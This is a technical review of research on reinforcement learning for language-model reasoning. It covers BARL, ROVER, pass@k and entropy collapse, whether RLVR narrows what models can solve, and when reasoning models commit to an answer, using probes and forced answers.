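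In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this framework to explain why a model might try one approach, reject it and go back. They first prove that ordinary reinforcement learning does not require this behaviour. If the right answer to each training problem is fixed, a policy that goes straight to it is at least as good as one that makes a mistake and corrects it. This is another form of the earlier result about answering at once.

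Zhang and colleagues' second theorem concerns a binary tree in which one leaf, equally likely to be any of them, carries a reward of 1. An agent that reaches a leaf without the reward can return to the root and try again. In a tree of depth 3, which has eight leaves, an adaptive agent rules out each leaf that fails and eventually finds the reward, so its expected reward is 1. They give 1/8 for the best policy that does not adapt, and the gap grows exponentially with depth.

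The size of the gap depends on how repeated attempts are handled. The figure of 1/8 is right for a policy that gets one attempt or goes to the same leaf every time. A policy that keeps no record of its failures but picks a random leaf on each of eight attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸, about 66%. The adaptive agent needs 4.5 attempts on average, and this number also grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

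A larger difference from a chain of thought is that the agent in the tree finds out for certain whether each leaf is right. A model that writes a candidate answer partway through its reasoning has to judge that answer itself. *ECHO* (2026) addresses adaptive behaviour in language agents, which are uncertain about the world outside the text and can interact with it to help resolve that uncertainty. For reasoning without outside feedback, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that expressing doubt helps a model keep acquiring information, even when no step has visibly failed. The paper assumes that expressions of doubt reduce uncertainty about the answer. It also reports that they are statistically informative about the answer, but this alone does not show that writing them improves the answer.

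### Training a model to change course

Zhang and colleagues turn their account into a training method called BARL. For each problem, the model writes five solutions, and BARL uses their answers and the correct answer as hypotheses. It divides each solution into steps of 128 tokens. After every step, it measures how likely the model would be to give the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. The change in this probability is the step's observed reward. For each hypothesis, BARL also calculates what the reward would have been if that hypothesis's answer were correct.

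BARL then weights each hypothesis by two factors. One is the probability that the model currently gives to that answer, and the other shrinks whenever the hypothesis's predicted reward differs from the observed one. At the setting used in the mathematics experiments, two steps with errors of 0.5 each multiply the weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The value of the next step is the weighted average of its values under all the hypotheses. If the model still gives an answer high probability after the observed rewards have contradicted it, steps that support that answer therefore get less credit. The observed rewards depend on the correct answer, which is available only in training, so the model has to learn to recognise, without them, when to switch.

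In a toy experiment, a small network had to write the token in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps, just enough to include all 27 possible triplets. The prompt was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the network learned to write 000 and 111 and did poorly on the new prompt. With BARL, it learned to move on to new triplets when earlier ones failed, and it generalised well. But the hypotheses used in training already included 222, and the episode ended as soon as the network wrote the right triplet. The experiment therefore supplied a candidate answer and feedback, both of which a model with a hard problem lacks.

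The mathematics experiments are a better test. Zhang and colleagues compared BARL with GRPO and with a method that rewards progress towards the correct answer without considering rival hypotheses. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
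| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL did best in every row, but it beat the progress reward by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, and this is the comparison that isolates the effect of rival hypotheses. For the two Qwen models, more than half of the gain over GRPO came from rewarding progress. The reduction in tokens was larger. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the smaller Qwen model several attempts per problem, BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress reward and up to 50% fewer than GRPO.

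The untrained version of the smaller Qwen model reconsidered its work more often than the BARL version but was less accurate. Zhang and colleagues estimated each step's contribution from its expected reward and the information it provided, and the BARL model's steps scored higher. Phrases such as "let's reconsider" are therefore weak evidence that a model is using its extra tokens to learn something.

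A model trained with GRPO and a limit of 32 tokens per response learned to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. Its accuracy on the training problems eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. It had memorised the training answers, so it no longer needed to delay on those problems, but it still had to work out the answers to unfamiliar ones.

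## Does training reward a model for keeping correct completions within reach?

The optimal value is the same at almost every prefix, but a model in training makes mistakes, so its expected reward depends on how likely it is to produce a correct completion.

### Two prefixes with the same optimal value

Suppose two prefixes each have eight possible completions. One completion is correct after the first prefix, and six are correct after the second. A correct completion earns 1 and any other earns 0, so the optimal value is 1 in both cases. If the model picks completions uniformly at random, its expected reward is 0.125 after the first prefix and 0.75 after the second.

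Outcome-based training responds to the average reward that follows each prefix. Suppose the model opens with each prefix half the time and completes it at random. Responses that begin with the first prefix earn 0.125 on average, and those that begin with the second earn 0.75. The overall average is 0.4375, so a method such as GRPO, which compares rewards with the average, makes the second prefix more likely. This preference would disappear if the model learned to complete both prefixes correctly every time, because both would then earn 1.

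The number of correct completions matters only insofar as it affects their total probability. If the model gave the single correct completion after the first prefix a probability of 0.9, and each of the six after the second a probability of 0.05, the first prefix would be better, with a total of 0.9 against 0.3. Extra wrong completions don't help. Adding eight of them after the second prefix would double the number of strings the model could choose from, but cut the prefix's value under random continuation to 0.375.

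### The soft value

Some training methods also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. From a given prefix, the training objective is a sum over completions y:

Σ π(y) × [R(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))]

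Here π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to y, and R(y) is its reward. To find the maximum, let Z be the reference model's average of exp(R/β), and define a new policy:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy. The most it can achieve is the soft value of the prefix:

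soft value = β log E_ref[exp(R/β)]

Rafailov and colleagues' equations for the token-level MDP lead to the same result. If there is no reward before the end, exp(soft value/β) at a prefix equals its average over the next token under the reference model. Repeating this step to the end of the text gives the average over complete strings.

The table assumes a uniform reference model.

| | One of eight correct | Six of eight correct |
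|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 1 | 1 |
| Value under random continuation | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

With β = 0.1, the best regularised policy is correct more than 99.9% of the time after either prefix, so the gap in soft value comes almost entirely from the penalty. To write the single correct completion every time, the policy must raise its probability from 1/8 to 1, which gives a penalty of 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21. When six completions are correct, the policy only has to raise their combined probability from 3/4 to 1, and the penalty is 0.1 × log(4/3), or about 0.03.

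Both soft values approach 1 as β shrinks, but the best policy is indifferent between the two prefixes only when β is exactly zero. If the reference model starts with each prefix equally often, the best policy chooses the second 65% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.1. For very small β, the policy reproduces the reference model's distribution over correct outputs, and six of the seven correct outputs begin with the second prefix.

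Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the penalty to zero by default in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, and note that most recent work does the same. Without the penalty, training favours the prefix with more correct completions only because the model can make mistakes.

### Choosing tokens by random continuation

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the value under random continuation is enough to find a correct answer. For each possible next token, its rule computes the probability that a uniformly random policy would reach a correct answer after that token, then picks the token with the highest probability. The probability is zero exactly when no correct completion follows the token. If any correct completion remains, the highest probability is positive, so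 the chosen token also leaves one available, and repeating the rule leads to a correct answer. In the toy model whose checker accepts aab, bba and bbb, the probabilities for the first token are 1/4 for a and 1/2 for b. The rule picks b and then b again, after which either token is correct.

The theorem assumes a finite tree, deterministic transitions, and a final reward that is either zero or one fixed amount. The rule can fail when rewards include partial credit. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the next choice, and another always leads to 0.6. The rule picks the second token because its average is 0.6 rather than 0.5, and so misses the reward of 1. The rule can also fail when transitions are random. Suppose a coin toss settles the outcome after one token, while another token has one correct completion in eight. The rule picks the first token because its average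 is 1/2 rather than 1/8, although a careful policy would succeed every time after the second. He and colleagues acknowledge that tool calls and intermediate feedback may violate their assumptions.

Always picking the token with the highest figure produces the same answer every time. To produce a variety of answers, He and colleagues draw each token with probability proportional to exp(figure/ρ), where ρ is a temperature. They prove a bound on the reward lost by doing this, and the bound shrinks to zero as ρ does. They then tried both rules on strings of three letters drawn from A to D, four of which were correct. The first rule always produced the same correct string. The second, with ρ = 1, produced all four and reportedly never failed. Drawing letters at ρ = 1 from the exact figures would produce a correct string only about 14% of the time, so the figures the algorithm learned must have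 differed from those in the theorem.

For a language model, nobody can calculate the exact figures. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, random continuation would hit a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. The practical algorithm, called ROVER, therefore samples responses from the model being trained. It represents a token's value as ρ times the change in that token's log-probability since the samples were drawn, and trains this value towards a target with two parts:

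- the response's reward minus the average reward of its group, which is the same for every token in the response
- the average value of all possible next tokens, with every token in the vocabulary counting equally

The second part is an average, and it is what remains of the random policy. It falls when the model's next-token probabilities become more lopsided, so ROVER lowers the target for tokens that lead to prefixes where this happens. When He and colleagues removed this part, the model's randomness collapsed, its responses became much shorter, and it solved far fewer problems when allowed many attempts. The experiments therefore support this way of maintaining diversity more directly than they support the theorem.

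ROVER raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base over seven benchmarks from 28.8% to 48.4%. The best of four standard methods, a GRPO variant called DAPO, reached 41.1%. ROVER's lead grew to 16.8 points on three sets of competition problems when each model had 256 attempts. With the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, its advantage in average accuracy was slight, at 36.5% against 35.3% for GRPO. Another language model sorted correct solutions to AIME problems by strategy, and ROVER produced 6.8% more distinct strategies than GRPO and 17.6% more than the average of the standard methods.

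Some of these strategies may not be valid. One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers formed by the rows add up to 999 and those formed by the columns add up to 99. In 32 samples each, the base model and the GRPO model used two strategies, while ROVER used four. One of the two extra solutions reaches the correct answer, 45, but includes the false claim that the top-left digit must be at least 5. The example grid in the question has a 0 there. He and colleagues also suggest that the base model lacks the extra strategies, which 32 samples do not show.

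### Training for success in several attempts

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With random completions, the first of the two prefixes has a pass@1 of 12.5%, a pass@8 of 66% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of the n samples, picked at random, include a correct one. With eight samples and one correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 50%.

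Average pass@1 and average pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

A developer who cares about repeated attempts can train for pass@k directly. A small increase in p, the probability that a single sample is correct, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much, because each of the k samples makes a difference only if the other k − 1 all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For any single problem, the exact gradient of pass@k therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1, and only the weighting between problems changes. At k = 8, the weight is about 3.1 for a problem with p = 0.125 and 0.0005 for one with p = 0.75.

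*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent methods train for pass@k by changing the reward, the estimate of each response's advantage, or the weights on the gradient. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is the usual name for training on automatically checked answers. The paper also cites Yu's objection that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective. One practical difficulty is that the formula's weight is greatest when p is zero, but then no sample is correct and training has no success to reinforce.

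### Base models overtake trained ones

The dispute over whether outcome-based training narrows what a model can solve began in earnest with Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly using the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

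They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
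| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the decline on the test problems came after step 150, when pass@1 was improving slowly. In a comparison of six algorithms, Reinforce++ finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the training problems, the test problems and a separate benchmark. The narrowing therefore depends on how long training runs and perhaps on the algorithm, although differences of half a point are too small to establish much.

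The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could already solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved one problem that the base model had not, but failed four that the base model had solved. With many attempts, a model can reach a correct mathematical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 such problems. A program is much less likely to pass every test by luck, and the programming results showed the same pattern.

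By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised performance well above the base model at every k tested. This difference fits how the two methods work. Outcome-based training can reinforce only responses that the model itself samples, whereas distillation supplies responses from the stronger model.

### What happens to entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is zero when one token is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, when the probability is split equally between two tokens. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tracked their average entropy. When nothing was done to maintain it, entropy fell almost to zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

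The relation between accuracy R and entropy H was regular enough to fit with two constants:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. Cui and colleagues used the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. They caution that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers have observed different patterns with different models and data.

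They explain the decline in entropy by the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the likely token has the higher advantage, training makes the choice more lopsided and reduces entropy. If the rare token has the higher advantage, training first makes the choice more even. In their runs, tokens that were already likely tended to have higher advantages, so entropy kept falling.

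A very small share of tokens had extremely high covariance. Applying a KL penalty only to these tokens raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Ordinary penalties on all tokens did not help. This suggests that the early loss of entropy had reduced accuracy as well as variety, at least in the larger model.

Lower entropy does not fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues. When they raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Token entropy is also a poor measure of how many different answers a model might reach, because a model can vary its wording and still always reach the same conclusion. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found trained models whose average token entropy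 had risen while the entropy of their final answers had fallen.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were more miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

### Does longer training reverse the narrowing?

The best-known contrary claim comes from ProRL (2025), which argues that the narrowing appears mainly in areas where the base model is already well trained, and that prolonged reinforcement learning can substantially expand what a model solves elsewhere. Its training method adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring, including a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically replaced.

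Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested this claim problem by problem. They gave the ProRL models and their base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same number of attempts at each question, from 1,024 to 16,384 depending on the benchmark. Of the 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, which partly supports the developers' argument, but losses outnumbered gains there too, by 113 to 39.

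The results on individual tasks vary widely:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.
- On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- On three other tasks, including a second graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown.

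Sampling luck produces some gains and losses even without training. If a model has a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a question, 4,096 attempts will include a success only 63% of the time, so two identical models would get different results on nearly half of such questions. But luck would produce gains and losses equally often on average, so it does not explain a ratio of 175 to 48. The imbalance was smaller for larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23.

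Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems in two ways, with supervised training on solutions and with reinforcement learning using DAPO. Given 256 attempts per question, the supervised model solved at least as many test questions as the original model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of questions with one attempt, compared with 36% for the supervised model, but with 256 attempts it solved 55%, compared with 67%.

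### Unlikely or out of reach?

Every string remains in the token-level tree despite these losses. A language model computes token probabilities with softmax, a function that never outputs exactly zero when its inputs are finite. Wu and colleagues point out that every finite completion the generation rules permit therefore keeps some probability. Training also leaves each completion's reward unchanged, so the optimal value of every prefix stays the same. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens uniformly at random would solve every problem with enough attempts. In these studies, "solvable" means that the model succeeds at least once within a stated number of attempts.

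Training can still make a correct solution far less likely. Wu and colleagues took questions that the model had solved before ProRL training but not after, and measured how likely it was to produce other models' correct solutions before and after training. For Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to AIME 2024 problems, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the typical token became about 20% less likely. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution would become about 10⁹⁶ times less likely. The chance of solving the problem need not fall nearly as far, because the model may have other ways to write a correct solution.

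The sampling procedure can also turn a low probability into zero. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. When the leading token has a probability of 0.90, at least one alternative remains, but if training raises it to 0.96, the procedure discards every alternative at that prefix. Some completions may therefore have become unreachable with this procedure even though the model still gave them a nonzero probability.

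### Gains hidden by losses

Studies from 2026 mostly accept that pass@k often falls at high k, but dispute that this shows the model gained no new abilities. Chen and colleagues describe the fall as a form of overtraining. A standard setup samples eight responses per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours.

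The estimate is slightly exaggerated, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% will occasionally produce one correct response in eight, and its pass@256 is only 23%. But such cases should be rare, and the training results fit the argument. After training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5 passes through the data, Chen and colleagues measured an average pass@1 of 37.3% and pass@256 of 75.2% on two hard benchmarks. After 20 passes, pass@1 had risen 0.4 points to 37.7%, while pass@256 had fallen 4.6 points to 70.6%.

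Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. In a separate experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight responses were wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from such a group, but they describe a reward of −1 for wrong responses, which can make the failed attempts less likely. Training on only these problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes lowered it. This experiment is better evidence than the totals because it separates learning on unsolved problems from further training on solved ones.

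*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly concludes that learning on hard problems can expand what the model solves but makes it forget how to solve easier ones. Pass@k can rise in areas unlike the training data, where the model forgets little, but forgetting hides the gain in heavily trained areas. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts help most. It recommends that training treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate tasks. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

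A model can also solve new problems just by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem needs 20 independent steps. At 70% reliability per step, the model solves it about once in 1,250 attempts, and its pass@256 is about 18%. At 95% reliability, it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but a test with 256 attempts would probably count the problem as newly solved. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers some evidence that training works this way in arithmetic, where it changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

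## When do reasoning models settle on an answer?

A model may consider several answers within a single attempt before settling on one. Commitment is the point in a trace after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. The text doesn't mark this point, so researchers have to infer it, and different methods can give different locations in the same trace.

### Forced answers, probabilities and probes

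The most direct way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to interrupt it. Researchers cut the trace after a sentence, insert the marker that ends the model's thinking, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of provisional answers. Each is the answer the model would give if it had to stop there, but without the interruption it might have kept weighing alternatives. Recording only the most likely answer also hides changes in confidence, because an answer whose probability falls from 90% to 55% is still the most likely.

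Letting the model continue from the cut doesn't show whether it had already settled on an answer if it always picks the most likely token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that such a model will reproduce the rest of the trace from any point in it. Its final answer is the same every time only because the procedure is deterministic.

Researchers can measure commitment from the model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they add up the probabilities of all the listed ways of writing "yes" at a given point, do the same for "no", and take the natural logarithm of the ratio of "yes" to "no". A value of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the combined probability. Commitment is the earliest point, before the answer appears in the text, at which the eventual answer has at least this lead and never falls behind again. Because the answer must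 stay ahead, researchers can identify this point only once the trace is complete.

This method leaves out everything the model might write other than the listed answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.0009 and "no" 0.0001, the 9-to-1 ratio counts as commitment to "yes", although the model will almost certainly write something else next. The result also depends on which phrasings are listed.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's internal activations. Probes can detect information that is not yet visible in the text, but the model may not use it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), probes could identify the carries in addition problems from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, which should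 have changed one digit of the answer. In 64 test pairs, the main version of this intervention never produced the predicted answer.

A probe can also detect a candidate that the model is about to mention rather than its final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. Using activations from just before the wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, and the second 22.1%, barely better than the 18.6% for guessing. In the model's conclusions, the final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

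The opposite happened with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where a different kind of probe predicted the final answer far better than the next candidate. Han and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference, because the model, the task and the probe had all changed. A probe that predicts the final answer is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless researchers have also tested whether it merely predicts the next candidate.

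### A sharp transition

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements with forced answers in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond. After every sentence of the trace, they forced the model to answer, recorded its confidence, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the complete trace. They made this comparison whether or not the final answer was correct, since they wanted to know when the model settled.

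The analysis includes only traces where the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This removes the questions where the model probably commits earliest. It also guarantees that confidence rises at some point in every remaining trace, though the rise could still be gradual.

The reasoning models studied usually settled on an answer suddenly. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. At most points, confidence was close either to its level without reasoning or to its level after the complete trace. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4 often reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the task,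 while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%.

This definition can disagree with the one based on probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability of the eventual one starts at 0.1. After each of the next four sentences it is 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. The largest gain comes with the first sentence, but the other answer becomes more likely after the second. The definition from Zhang and colleagues places commitment only at the fourth sentence. Scalena and colleagues report that confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels after the boundary, so such reversals were apparently not a problem in their data.

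### What the later text contributes

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that the steps accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction and made the model answer again. In one condition, they cut the trace off at the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining text. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

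| Share of numbers altered | Text up to the boundary | Text after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The earlier text matters more, but the comparison is uneven because a model with altered later text still has an intact derivation to read. Altering half the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so errors in the later text can affect the answer too.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that a model given a completed chain of thought tends to repeat the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. In tests of this kind, altering a step may therefore have little effect just because the answer appears elsewhere in the text, even if the model needed that step to find it.

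If the later text contributes little, a model could save tokens by stopping at the boundary. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on MATH-500 traces to recognise when a provisional answer was the final one, and stopped the model once a probe had indicated this for two sentences in a row. The table gives the median percentage of reasoning tokens saved.

| Model | MATH-500 | Range over the other three sets |
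|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 35 | 6–35 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 55 | 40–44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 13–55 |

In some settings, stopping early lowered accuracy by more than the negligible amount the abstract describes. When gpt-oss-20b stopped at the probe's first signal on MATH-500, it saved an average of 39% of its tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy, which fell from about 80% to 71%. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, the model lost 11 percentage points of accuracy and saved only 6% of its tokens. The probes still worked better than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, so they were picking up information about individual traces.

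### How the timing varies

Zhang and colleagues measured commitment in much simpler tasks. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even, or whether one sum was larger than another. The model had to write a short structured response that ended with its answer.

| Task | Traces | Average token at which the verdict appears | Average lead, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 43 | 17 |
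| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 96 | 54 | 20 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41 | 17 |
| Comparing two sums | 64 | 37 | 31 |

The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and the verdict. In the comparison task, the model committed after about six tokens on average. It was right 84% of the time, and in eight traces it committed early to a wrong verdict. The lead depends partly on the required format, since extra lines between the calculation and the verdict would lengthen it. A replication with stricter formatting found shorter but still positive leads.

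A third approach compares when a model commits to an answer with when it states that answer in the text. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven benchmarks. They applied each model's output layer to its internal activations, which gives a provisional probability for every token. They counted the model as committed at any step where the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer.

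Suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability passes 0.3 at step 4, and the answer first appears in the text at step 9. The two measures disagree at steps 4 to 8, so they agree on 50% of steps. Agreement averaged 61.9% across all models and benchmarks. It ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MMLU-Pro.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping categories. The largest, at 58.0%, was "confabulated steps", where the model keeps writing while the probability of the answer barely changes. This is a share of the mismatches their detectors found, so it does not mean that 58% of all reasoning came after commitment. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which supports their interpretation.

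A low agreement score is not necessarily a fault. A person who solves a problem, checks the result and only then states it would get a low score too. The measure also tracks the probability of the correct answer, not of the answer the model gives. If a model settles on a wrong answer, the probability of the correct one may stay low throughout, so the measure cannot show when the model settled.

Larger models settled on an answer earlier when the question was easier. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using probes, forced answers and a monitor that read only the text. The probes could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor could, especially on MMLU questions, which mainly require recall. The reasoning made more difference on the harder GPQA-Diamond. Stopping early cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU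 and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

The studies disagree about what most affects when a model settles on an answer. Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty, Scalena and colleagues found that model family had a stronger effect, and Li and colleagues found that results varied more between benchmarks than between models. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the ones most likely to reveal an effect of difficulty.

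Other experiments found little sign of an early decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed the activations of a model that chooses actions and can abstain. The probe's score for predicting the decision was between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.63 for a predictor that used only text. The probe's score rose to 0.976 at the end, but the activations there may just reflect a decision that the model has already written down. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models that eventually answered correctly could do so after the first step in fewer than 5% of cases. In most of those cases, then, the model had not committed to the correct answer at the very start, but it could have done so a quarter of the way through.

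### Settling too early on a wrong answer

Early commitment wastes tokens if the answer is right, but it does more harm if the answer is wrong and the rest of the reasoning fails to correct it. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

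Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B 210 times, using five system prompts, with thinking mode on in half the runs. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times. It made no recommendation in the other six runs. Nine of the ten correct answers came from the 105 runs with thinking, so thinking helped, but rarely. An earlier version of the experiment suggested a larger benefit. It limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and many runs with thinking ended before the model gave an answer, which made the error rate with thinking look lower. When the limit was 4,096 tokens, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

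A model that gives a wrong answer may have chosen it before reasoning or reached it through reasoning. To look for an earlier choice, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs where the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking by default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this late in the process.

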